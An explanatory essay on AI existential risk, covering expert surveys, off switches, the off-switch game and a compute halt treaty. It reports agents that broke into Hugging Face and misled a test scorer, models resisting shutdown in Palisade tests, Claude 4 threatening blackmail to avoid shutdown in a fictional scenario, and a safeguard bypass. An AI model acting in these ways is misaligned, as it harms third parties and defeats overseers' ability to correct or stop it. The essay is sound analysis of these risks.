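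The selection effect also hides only extinctions. Survivors would have recorded a technological accident that killed a tenth of humanity, and no accident has come close to that toll. If past technologies had carried a high risk of extinction, they would probably have caused some catastrophes on this smaller scale. The absence of such catastrophes is evidence that past technologies were fairly safe, but it supports optimism about AI only if AI resembles those technologies.

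### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that a good record can continue indefinitely. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls without finding a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, not care or wisdom. They can't put a ball back, meaning that they can't uninvent a technology.

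His main example is nuclear weapons, which are hard to build because they need enriched uranium or plutonium. Physicists could not have known this before they did the research. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and a battery, a few angry people could have destroyed city after city. Bostrom describes four kinds of black ball:

- a weapon so easy to make that small groups can cause mass destruction;
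- a weapon that gives powerful states a strong reason to strike first;
- a technology that leads many people to do slight damage, which adds up to ruin;
- a technology with a danger that its makers overlook. In the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, a hydrogen bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the expected six, because its designers had missed a reaction in the lithium fuel.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses this term for a world in which governments can't reliably prevent crimes, no authority can solve global problems, and people have very varied motives, including destructive ones. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

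The record of past technology can't show how AI will turn out. If one technology in 1,000 is catastrophic, a civilisation has a 90% chance of developing 100 without a catastrophe, but only a 37% chance of developing 1,000. Early in that process, it would probably have a clean record and good reason to feel confident.

The urn analogy is flawed too, because it fixes each ball's colour before anyone draws it. Amodei thinks the risk from AI depends instead on how developers build it. One technology can also protect against another, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. Bostrom allows for this by recommending that people speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. He acknowledges that his stronger remedies, extensive surveillance and effective global government, would bring a risk of tyranny. If there were no black ball, a society that adopted them would have accepted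 the surveillance and the risk of tyranny needlessly.

### Withdrawing a technology

An optimist can reply that people don't need to un-invent a bad technology if they can stop using it in time. People have stopped using bad technologies before, though some took much longer to abandon than others.

| Technology | First serious warning | Withdrawal | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | United States, 1996; last country, 2021 | 74 years; 99 years |
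| Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | 1974 | Rich countries, 1996; the rest, 2010 | 22 years; 36 years |
| Thalidomide | 1959, nerve damage; November 1961, birth defects | West Germany, November 1961 | About two years; under two weeks |

Engineers at General Motors found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Public health scientists warned about it the next year, and several refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924. But leaded petrol stayed in wide use for decades, partly because the industry paid for much of the research and the harm to the public was spread too thinly to identify particular victims. Catalytic converters did much to change this. Most new American cars had them from 1975, and lead ruins them, so filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol. Evidence of how lead damages children's brains then helped regulators to phase out leaded petrol. Algeria was the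 last country to sell it for cars, and stopped in 2021.

CFCs were gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay for phasing out CFCs.

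Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It left about 10,000 children with severe birth defects. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the manufacturer in mid-November 1961, and the company withdrew the drug later that month, after a newspaper reported the danger. One company controlled the German supply, such birth defects were otherwise rare enough to stand out, and patients could take other sedatives. The United States largely avoided the harm because Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety.

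Few producers, a good substitute and visible harm all made withdrawal easier. Frontier AI today has few producers, and narrow models can replace it for some tasks. But in each of these past cases, supply depended on producers continuing to make the product. Leaded petrol runs out when refineries stop adding lead, but people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them after its developer stops.

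The damage in all three cases was also slow or limited enough that people could still act. The induction works well for such dangers, but it gives little evidence about a danger that arrives all at once or a system that resists withdrawal. Kelsey's decision is the better model there, because she required evidence before the drug went on sale.

Withdrawing a technology can also be a mistake. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nuclear reactors and burned more coal. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. A government can reverse such a decision, as American regulators did in 1998 when they approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, but it can't undo any deaths the withdrawal has already caused.

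### What AI researchers estimate

Because the historical evidence is so inconclusive, journalists and campaigners often cite experts' probability estimates. AI Impacts, a Californian research project, runs the best-known survey. It published its latest results in September 2026, but researchers had answered in December 2024, long before the Hugging Face break-in. The main question was how likely progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity (reprinted in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

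AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading AI venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that there is no expert consensus for outsiders to follow.

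Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer but much smaller survey, which the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Of 103 researchers, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. That figure is the share of researchers who gave this answer, not the probability of a catastrophe, and a "major risk" need not mean extinction.

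The low response rate is an obvious reason to doubt the results. When AI Impacts combined three versions of its question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a risk of at least 10%, but that 51% is only about 4% of everyone invited. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried hadn't opened the previous round's survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups they checked had responded at similar rates, but this doesn't show what the people who didn't answer think. The bias could also run the other way. Staff at frontier companies publish less than they used to, so the sample probably includes too few of them.

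The wording is also a problem because it sets no time limit and combines extinction with permanent loss of power, which some people might survive in comfort. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction. Small changes in a question can also produce inconsistent answers. In 2023 the median estimate was 5% for catastrophe from AI in general but 10% for catastrophe from human inability to control AI, which is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. In the latest round, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automated until 2098.

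The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a similar question. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, produced an estimate of about 3% for extinction from AI this century. People who attend an event on AI risk are more likely to be worried already, and practised forecasters may give too little weight to unprecedented events.

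Agreement isn't necessarily a sign of accuracy either. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and most answers were fairly close to it. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, forecasters or experts, so the models were probably repeating published figures to some extent. Researchers read those figures too, and some may settle on 10% because it is familiar.

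Definitions of catastrophe also vary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts considered 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against adding the 24 risks together because they overlap.

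In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that such numbers make claims seem scientific when there is no data behind them. She is right that nobody can check them the way one checks a weather forecaster, by counting how often it rains on days with a 10% forecast. The estimates also change as people repeat them. Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk above 10% "within the next decade", but Shendruk's article reports this as a risk by 2030.

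The surveys are still good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, so it is hard to dismiss as a fantasy of a few campaigners. They are poor evidence of whether the true risk is 1% or 20%, a difference that greatly affects the break-even calculations. Researchers who report a risk also disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.

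## Whether a dangerous system can be switched off

An engineer can stop a computer program in seconds, and many optimists count on this. In a podcast debate with Harris on 28 June 2023, Andreessen said that people can switch off a system that goes wrong (Harris, 2023, *Debating the Future of AI*). Harris replied that they may not be able to once society depends on it.

Both could be right, because Andreessen was talking about the machine and Harris about the people who would have to manage without it. Whether a shutdown succeeds depends on five conditions:

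- Someone notices the danger in time.
- That person has the authority to stop the system, or can quickly reach someone who does.
- The order reaches every running copy.
- People can bear the cost of going without the system.
- The system does not resist.

If each of the five conditions has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 99% each, it is 95%. A failure isn't always final, since people who miss a problem at first may catch it while the damage can still be repaired.

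### Noticing in time

Even a simple program can do great harm before anyone stops it. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. Staff needed about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The program had no aims and did nothing to protect itself, but the staff didn't know which part of their system was at fault, and one attempted repair made things worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that nobody had acted on automatic emails that pointed to an error before trading opened.

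OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The dates in the table come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main phase of the attack begins |
| 11 | The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
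| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face contained the attack two days after the agents entered its production systems, but OpenAI took another week to discover that the agents were its own. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its machines but couldn't switch them off, because they were running somewhere else and it didn't know where. OpenAI could have switched them off at any time but didn't know that it needed to. OpenAI has admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

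The faster agents act, the more they can do before anyone discovers them. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, or two to three a minute on average. OpenAI's new procedure gives staff up to 30 minutes to decide whether an alert is a false alarm. At the July pace, the agents would take roughly 75 more actions in that time. The 30-minute limit is a great improvement on 12 days, but it helps only if the monitor raises an alert.

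The agents also made their conduct harder to notice. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep AI under control, to examine the incident. The two organisations identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. By their account, the agents spent most of their effort trying to persuade the test's automated scorer that they had earned their results honestly. Although the agents were hiding from the scorer and not from anyone who might shut them down, a false record can mislead anyone who reads it, so a system can delay its own shutdown without intending to.

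Some security specialists blame OpenAI more than its models. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity veteran quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, called the break-in a failure of control, because a properly contained model could not have done what these agents did. If he is right, better engineering would have prevented the attack. But if that engineering failed, OpenAI would still have been unable to see what its agents were doing, and an off switch is meant for that situation.

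Noticing was the only one of the five conditions that clearly failed at OpenAI. The company had authority over its agents and ran them on systems that it could stop. Once it knew about the attack, it shut down its model-testing systems, with modest disruption to its own research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, so no customers had to go without it. Nobody tried to stop the agents during the attack, so it is unknown whether they would have resisted.

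OpenAI took even longer, about two months, to notice its agents' access to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Switching off the agents after that long can prevent further access but can't undo what they have already done.

### Who gives the order

Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 because of a directive from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order came quickly, and the danger was in dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the directive. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, describes this as the first known use of US export control powers in this way.

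The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut everyone off because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to tell the company it no longer needed a licence to export the models.

Export controls are a poor way to shut down a system that has escaped human control, because they govern which foreigners may receive a technology. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have obeyed the order and kept Fable 5 running for every American customer. Complying in this way would not have stopped a model that was attacking computer networks, a gap the AI Kill Switch Act would fill.

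It is doubtful that Fable 5 was dangerous enough to justify the order. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with access to the other models could repeat the comparison. To get the controls lifted, the company trained an extra filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this also means that harmless requests from programmers are blocked more often than before.

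A government that can act within hours will sometimes act by mistake. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. It still believes that governments should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. Because such a process takes time, a sensible law might let officials suspend a model at once, but have the suspension lapse unless they publish their evidence within a few days.

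The power to switch models off also gives officials leverage over companies they dislike. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that summer, and Fortune (2026) observed that open hostility with the Trump administration could hinder the sale, as could the risk of the government switching the models off again. Such pressure makes companies more likely to obey orders, including unjustified ones they might otherwise challenge.

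The suspension shows that an American authority can shut down a privately held model in one evening when its developer cooperates. Anthropic could reach every copy, including those it offered through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Customers could cope with the loss because the model had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models still worked. The suspension did not test whether Fable 5 would resist being shut down.

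### Copies nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can shut down every copy. Amazon's Ergo fills 1.1 terabytes, which takes about two and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. To recall Ergo, a government would have to act on the day of its release, before anyone had tested it for long. After that, officials could order cloud companies to stop running the model and could prosecute people who kept it, but they would first have to find the copies, including those abroad.

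Published weights can also help people respond to a dangerous system. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the records of the July attack with Fable 5 and an earlier Anthropic model. Both refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had no such restriction. Although nobody can recall open models, they make it easier to switch off a private one, because customers who have a substitute lose less.

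California's legislature tried to require an off switch in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same ability for customers who used their machines to train or run such a model.

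Developers of open models objected that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers. Legislators therefore limited the shutdown duty to models and modified versions that the developer still controlled. Without that change, the bill would have made it practically impossible to publish the weights of a very large model, but the change exempted the copies that are hardest to stop. More careful wording can't remove this trade-off, because the developer has lost control of those copies.

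Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings, but he did not single out the shutdown duty. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents but does not require an off switch. Reporting at least helps people notice problems, which OpenAI had failed to do.

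The European Union's AI Act sets a narrower requirement for uses it classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. The people overseeing these systems must be able to halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. This stops only one installation, so a hospital could stop a faulty program on its own wards without affecting the same model elsewhere.

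### The cost of going without

Harris's reply concerns systems that people could stop but wouldn't dare to. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, an example of what can happen when a widely used program fails. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many machines stayed down for days because staff had to repair them by hand. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

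Suppose shutting down a system costs *C*, and leaving it running would cause damage worth *H* with probability *p*. Someone who wants to minimise expected losses should shut it down when *p* × *H* exceeds *C*. If *C* is $5 billion and *H* is $200 billion, they should shut it down at any probability above 2.5%. If society's reliance on the system raises *C* to $50 billion, the probability has to exceed 25%. Officials would then need much stronger evidence, and the system would keep running while they waited for it.

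This is a more exact version of Harris's point. Dependence leaves the off switch in place but makes people slower to use it. They will also hesitate more than the formula justifies, because everyone can see the losses an official causes by ordering a shutdown, but not the disaster it may have prevented. If the possible damage is human extinction, a shutdown is justified under the formula whatever the losses from the outage, unless *p* is very small. Officials would still have to believe the estimate.

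Whether a dangerous system can be switched off depends heavily on preparation. A hospital can lower its own *C* by keeping a second system, or staff who can work without one. SB 1047 included a requirement that developers take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governments can also settle in advance when to stop. If the S&P 500 index falls by 7% before mid-afternoon, American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes without an official having to order it. They did so four times in March 2020. A similar rule for AI agents would need something as easy to measure as a share index, which is harder to find.

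### Why a system might resist

In a 1951 radio talk, Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked how hard it would be to switch off a machine that could disable its own switch.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine would resist being switched off for the sake of its other goals. This argument goes back to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Soares's remark about fetching coffee comes from Russell. Suppose a robot values only delivering a cup of coffee, and there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off on the way. Disabling the switch raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 90% to 100%, so it has a reason to do so even though it is indifferent to its own existence.

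Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument proves less than people think. A real system may have several goals, some of which may count against resisting shutdown. If the robot values the coffee at 1 but counts disobeying its owner as a loss of 0.2, disabling the switch is worth 0.8 to it, while leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9. Thorstad also points out that the argument has to cover situations in which the system's actions would lead to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back many goals, so a system with such goals would have reason to accept being shut down.

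Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that developers have no reliable way to give a system those additional goals. Thorstad's objection shows that the danger depends on all of a system's aims and how it weighs them, which nobody can work out from the usefulness of staying switched on. It doesn't show that developers can reliably instil the additional goals.

Developers can't easily solve the problem by rewarding shutdown. If the robot values being switched off at less than the 0.9 it expects from carrying on, it will try to prevent the shutdown, and if it values it at more, it will try to cause the shutdown, perhaps by misbehaving. It will leave the switch alone only if the two values are equal and stay equal as circumstances change. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a general version of this result under six assumptions about how an agent forms its preferences.

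Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what follows from the button, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad questions whether agents must be like this. His dog, for example, would like to eat what it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference without a command is little help in predicting what it will do when given one. Language models are trained heavily to follow instructions, so they may resemble the dog more than the coffee robot.

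### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions in which a machine would have an incentive to keep its off switch working. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human, while being switched off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is, so it doesn't know *U*. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

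If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything the robot thinks possible. If it waits, a rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never lower than E[*U*] or 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that its action is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its switch working, even though it is fairly confident its plan is good.

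People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *r*, waiting is worth 8 − 10*r*.

| Robot's choice | Average result if the action is good | Average result if the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act immediately | +10 | −10 | 6 |
| Wait for a human who is always right | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait for a human who is wrong 10% of the time | +9 | −1 | 7 |
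| Wait for a human who is wrong 20% of the time | +8 | −2 | 6 |

Waiting has no advantage once the human errs 20% of the time, because the robot's own chance of being wrong is also 20%. In general, when a good and a bad action have equal and opposite values, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that was 99% sure of its plan would ignore a human who erred more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

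The result is uncomfortable if AI systems come to know more than people, because they have less reason to defer as they grow more confident. That reason is stronger when a mistake could do great harm. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of being worth −1,000. Acting immediately has an expected value of 9.9 − 10, or −0.1. If the human errs with probability *r*, waiting for their decision has an expected value of 9.9 − 19.9*r*, which is positive even if they err nearly half the time. So a system that takes seriously a small chance of causing a disaster still has a strong reason to ask. Consulting a human is also worthwhile if, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, the human errs mostly in unimportant decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended their analysis to any pattern of human error and found that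 the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Waiting for approval also takes time, which the game leaves out. If a person had spent one minute approving each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded, it would have taken 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. A company would be tempted to approve actions in bulk or let the agent proceed unless someone objected. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a "safety tax" and argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance so much that developers should first establish how likely systems are to resist shutdown.

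The result depends on the robot aiming for what is best for the human and treating the human's choice as information about it. If the robot treats a shutdown as a random event, waiting is never better than the best of its other options. If its only aim is to get the coffee, it gains nothing from human advice about whether coffee is a good idea. Today's frontier models don't have the required aim built in, and nobody can yet confirm that training has left a model uncertain about what people want and disposed to find out. The game is useful as a specification for a safe system, but it doesn't predict how existing systems will behave.

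### What the shutdown tests found

Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested 13 leading models. They gave each model a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned it that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The table gives the results for the three most capable models tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4.

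| What the researchers told the model about shutdown | Model | Share of runs in which it resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Only the warning | o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 88% to 95% |
| To comply | GPT-5 | 0% |
| To comply | o3 | 2% |
| To comply | Grok 4 | 72% |
| To comply even if that interfered with the task | Grok 4 | 67% |
| To put shutdown before every other instruction | Grok 4 | 2% |

Other reports of the tests give different figures. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, a stricter instruction raised the rate at which Grok 4 refused to shut down from 93% to 97%. The two accounts probably describe different versions of the test, so no single percentage is a good measure of how a model would behave elsewhere.

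In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team attributed the resistance to the instructions. The models had been asked to finish the problems and were at first given no reason to think that shutdown mattered more. The team examined the reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main task. The resistance stopped when the team made clear that shutdown took priority.

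Thorstad describes further tests by the same team in which three leading models stopped resisting when they were told exactly how to comply. They also complied when they were told that the researchers were going to wipe them and install a more capable system. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted harder then, so this result is good evidence against a survival instinct.

Palisade replied that clearer instructions reduce resistance to shutdown but often don't end it. Its researchers added that models outside the laboratory "will often face conflicting instructions", Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports. The two teams have since largely agreed that the models were trying to finish a task rather than stay alive. That should reassure anyone who feared the models had developed a will to live, but it doesn't refute Omohundro, who expected machines to resist shutdown in order to complete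 their tasks.

Thorstad considers the tests weak evidence about catastrophes. They involved one kind of task, in which resistance harmed nobody, and most of the resistance that persisted came from Grok 4. He reads the results for the other 12 models largely as evidence against widespread resistance. Anthropic got a more disturbing result in a test set in a fictional office, where Claude 4 threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. This shows that a model can act this way in a situation designed to tempt it, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

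Even low rates of disobedience matter when a company runs many agents. If 2% of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident had ignored an order to stop, 24 would have carried on. But OpenAI would not have had to rely on their obedience, because the operator of a data centre can stop the machines from outside. Palisade's models could interfere with the shutdown because it took place on a machine they were using. Resistance becomes a serious obstacle when a system can reach its own controls, run on computers its owner doesn't know about, or persuade the people in charge that nothing is wrong.

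## Whether a halt can be verified and enforced

OpenAI could have stopped its agents in July 2026 because it controlled the machines they ran on. A government that wants a rival country to stop training AI does not control the rival's machines and may not even know where they are. A halt between countries therefore needs a limit that inspectors can measure, a way to detect breaches, and a reason for each country to comply even when it thinks it could cheat.

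### Why inspectors would count chips

Compute is easier to police than the data and algorithms a developer also needs, because those fit on a drive while a frontier training run takes a building full of scarce hardware. To do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 American households. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but such a site is still hard to hide.

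Few companies make AI hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Outsiders can already count many of the chips. *Our latest work*, from the American research group Epoch AI, lists a tool the group released in April 2026 that shows which companies own the leading AI chips.

Knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to know what it is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals depend on technology that isn't yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Until the technology improves enough, inspectors would have to visit the machines.

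In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job their chips run, so that auditors can see how much compute goes into making models more capable. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but extra audits could keep the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to check a slowdown, but probably not a halt. If 6% of a company's 100,000 H100s went undetected, those 6,000 chips could do 10²⁴ operations in about five days.

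### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from four researchers at MIRI, the institute that Soares runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would join later. The institute set out the draft's fifteen articles more briefly in MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Its limits apply to the total compute used in training:

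| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and expected compute, and both American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of post-training (further training of an existing model) | Prohibited |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low. About 30 models had already used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Under them, Amazon could have trained Ergo on only about 3 trillion tokens, not the 20 trillion assumed earlier. Existing models could stay in use, and the coalition could authorise some specialised training, for example in medicine.

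Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to move them to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would search for unregistered chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies. A new technical body would track chips from the factory onwards, and chip factories that refused monitoring would have to close.

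At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to do 10²⁴ operations, so a small cluster could hardly train a large model from scratch. But it could exceed the post-training limit in about six months, so someone could download a strong open-weights model and improve it illegally on machines that the draft doesn't require anyone to register.

Under the draft, a country that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection at short notice. The accused country would have five days to respond to an inquiry. If the coalition's Executive Council confirmed a breach, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions. The draft also allows, as a last resort, the cyber and military attacks that Yudkowsky defends.

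The Council is the plan's weak point, because it decides unanimously and would at first consist only of the United States and China. It approves the short-notice inspections, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries also use their own intelligence services to check compliance. A country that lost confidence could leave with 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to stop it keeping the means to build a superintelligence.

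Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. It might end once alignment researchers had a several-year record of solving problems and agreed on methods that work. Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for such an agreement today, and they repeat this in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

### A limit that has to keep falling

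Like the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, MIRI's limits would become outdated as training methods improved. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a developer can do with the permitted compute what once took *gᵗ* times as much. At *g* = 3, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models after three years that once needed 27 times as much compute. At *g* = 6, the factor is 216. To prevent progress, the limit would have to fall by the same factor, to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP at *g* = 3 or 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP at *g* = 6.

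A fixed limit on compute would still slow development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithms have become two to six times more efficient each year. If efficiency triples each year (*g* = 3), effective compute grows 15-fold. Freezing compute would leave only the threefold gain from algorithms, which is about 40% of the previous pace on a logarithmic scale.

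Estimates of *g* vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers it from what people pay to run open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' abilities with the compute used to train them. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, focusing mainly on the cost of running models. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the figure was about 4, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, based on how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls.

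| Source of estimate | Yearly gain (*g*) | Gain over three years | What a 10²⁴ limit would have to become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 16 | 6.3 × 10²² |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 64 | 1.6 × 10²² |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models | 6 | 216 | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| The same, models with the best algorithms | 9 (range 3 to 40) | 729 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
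| MIRI | 60 | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

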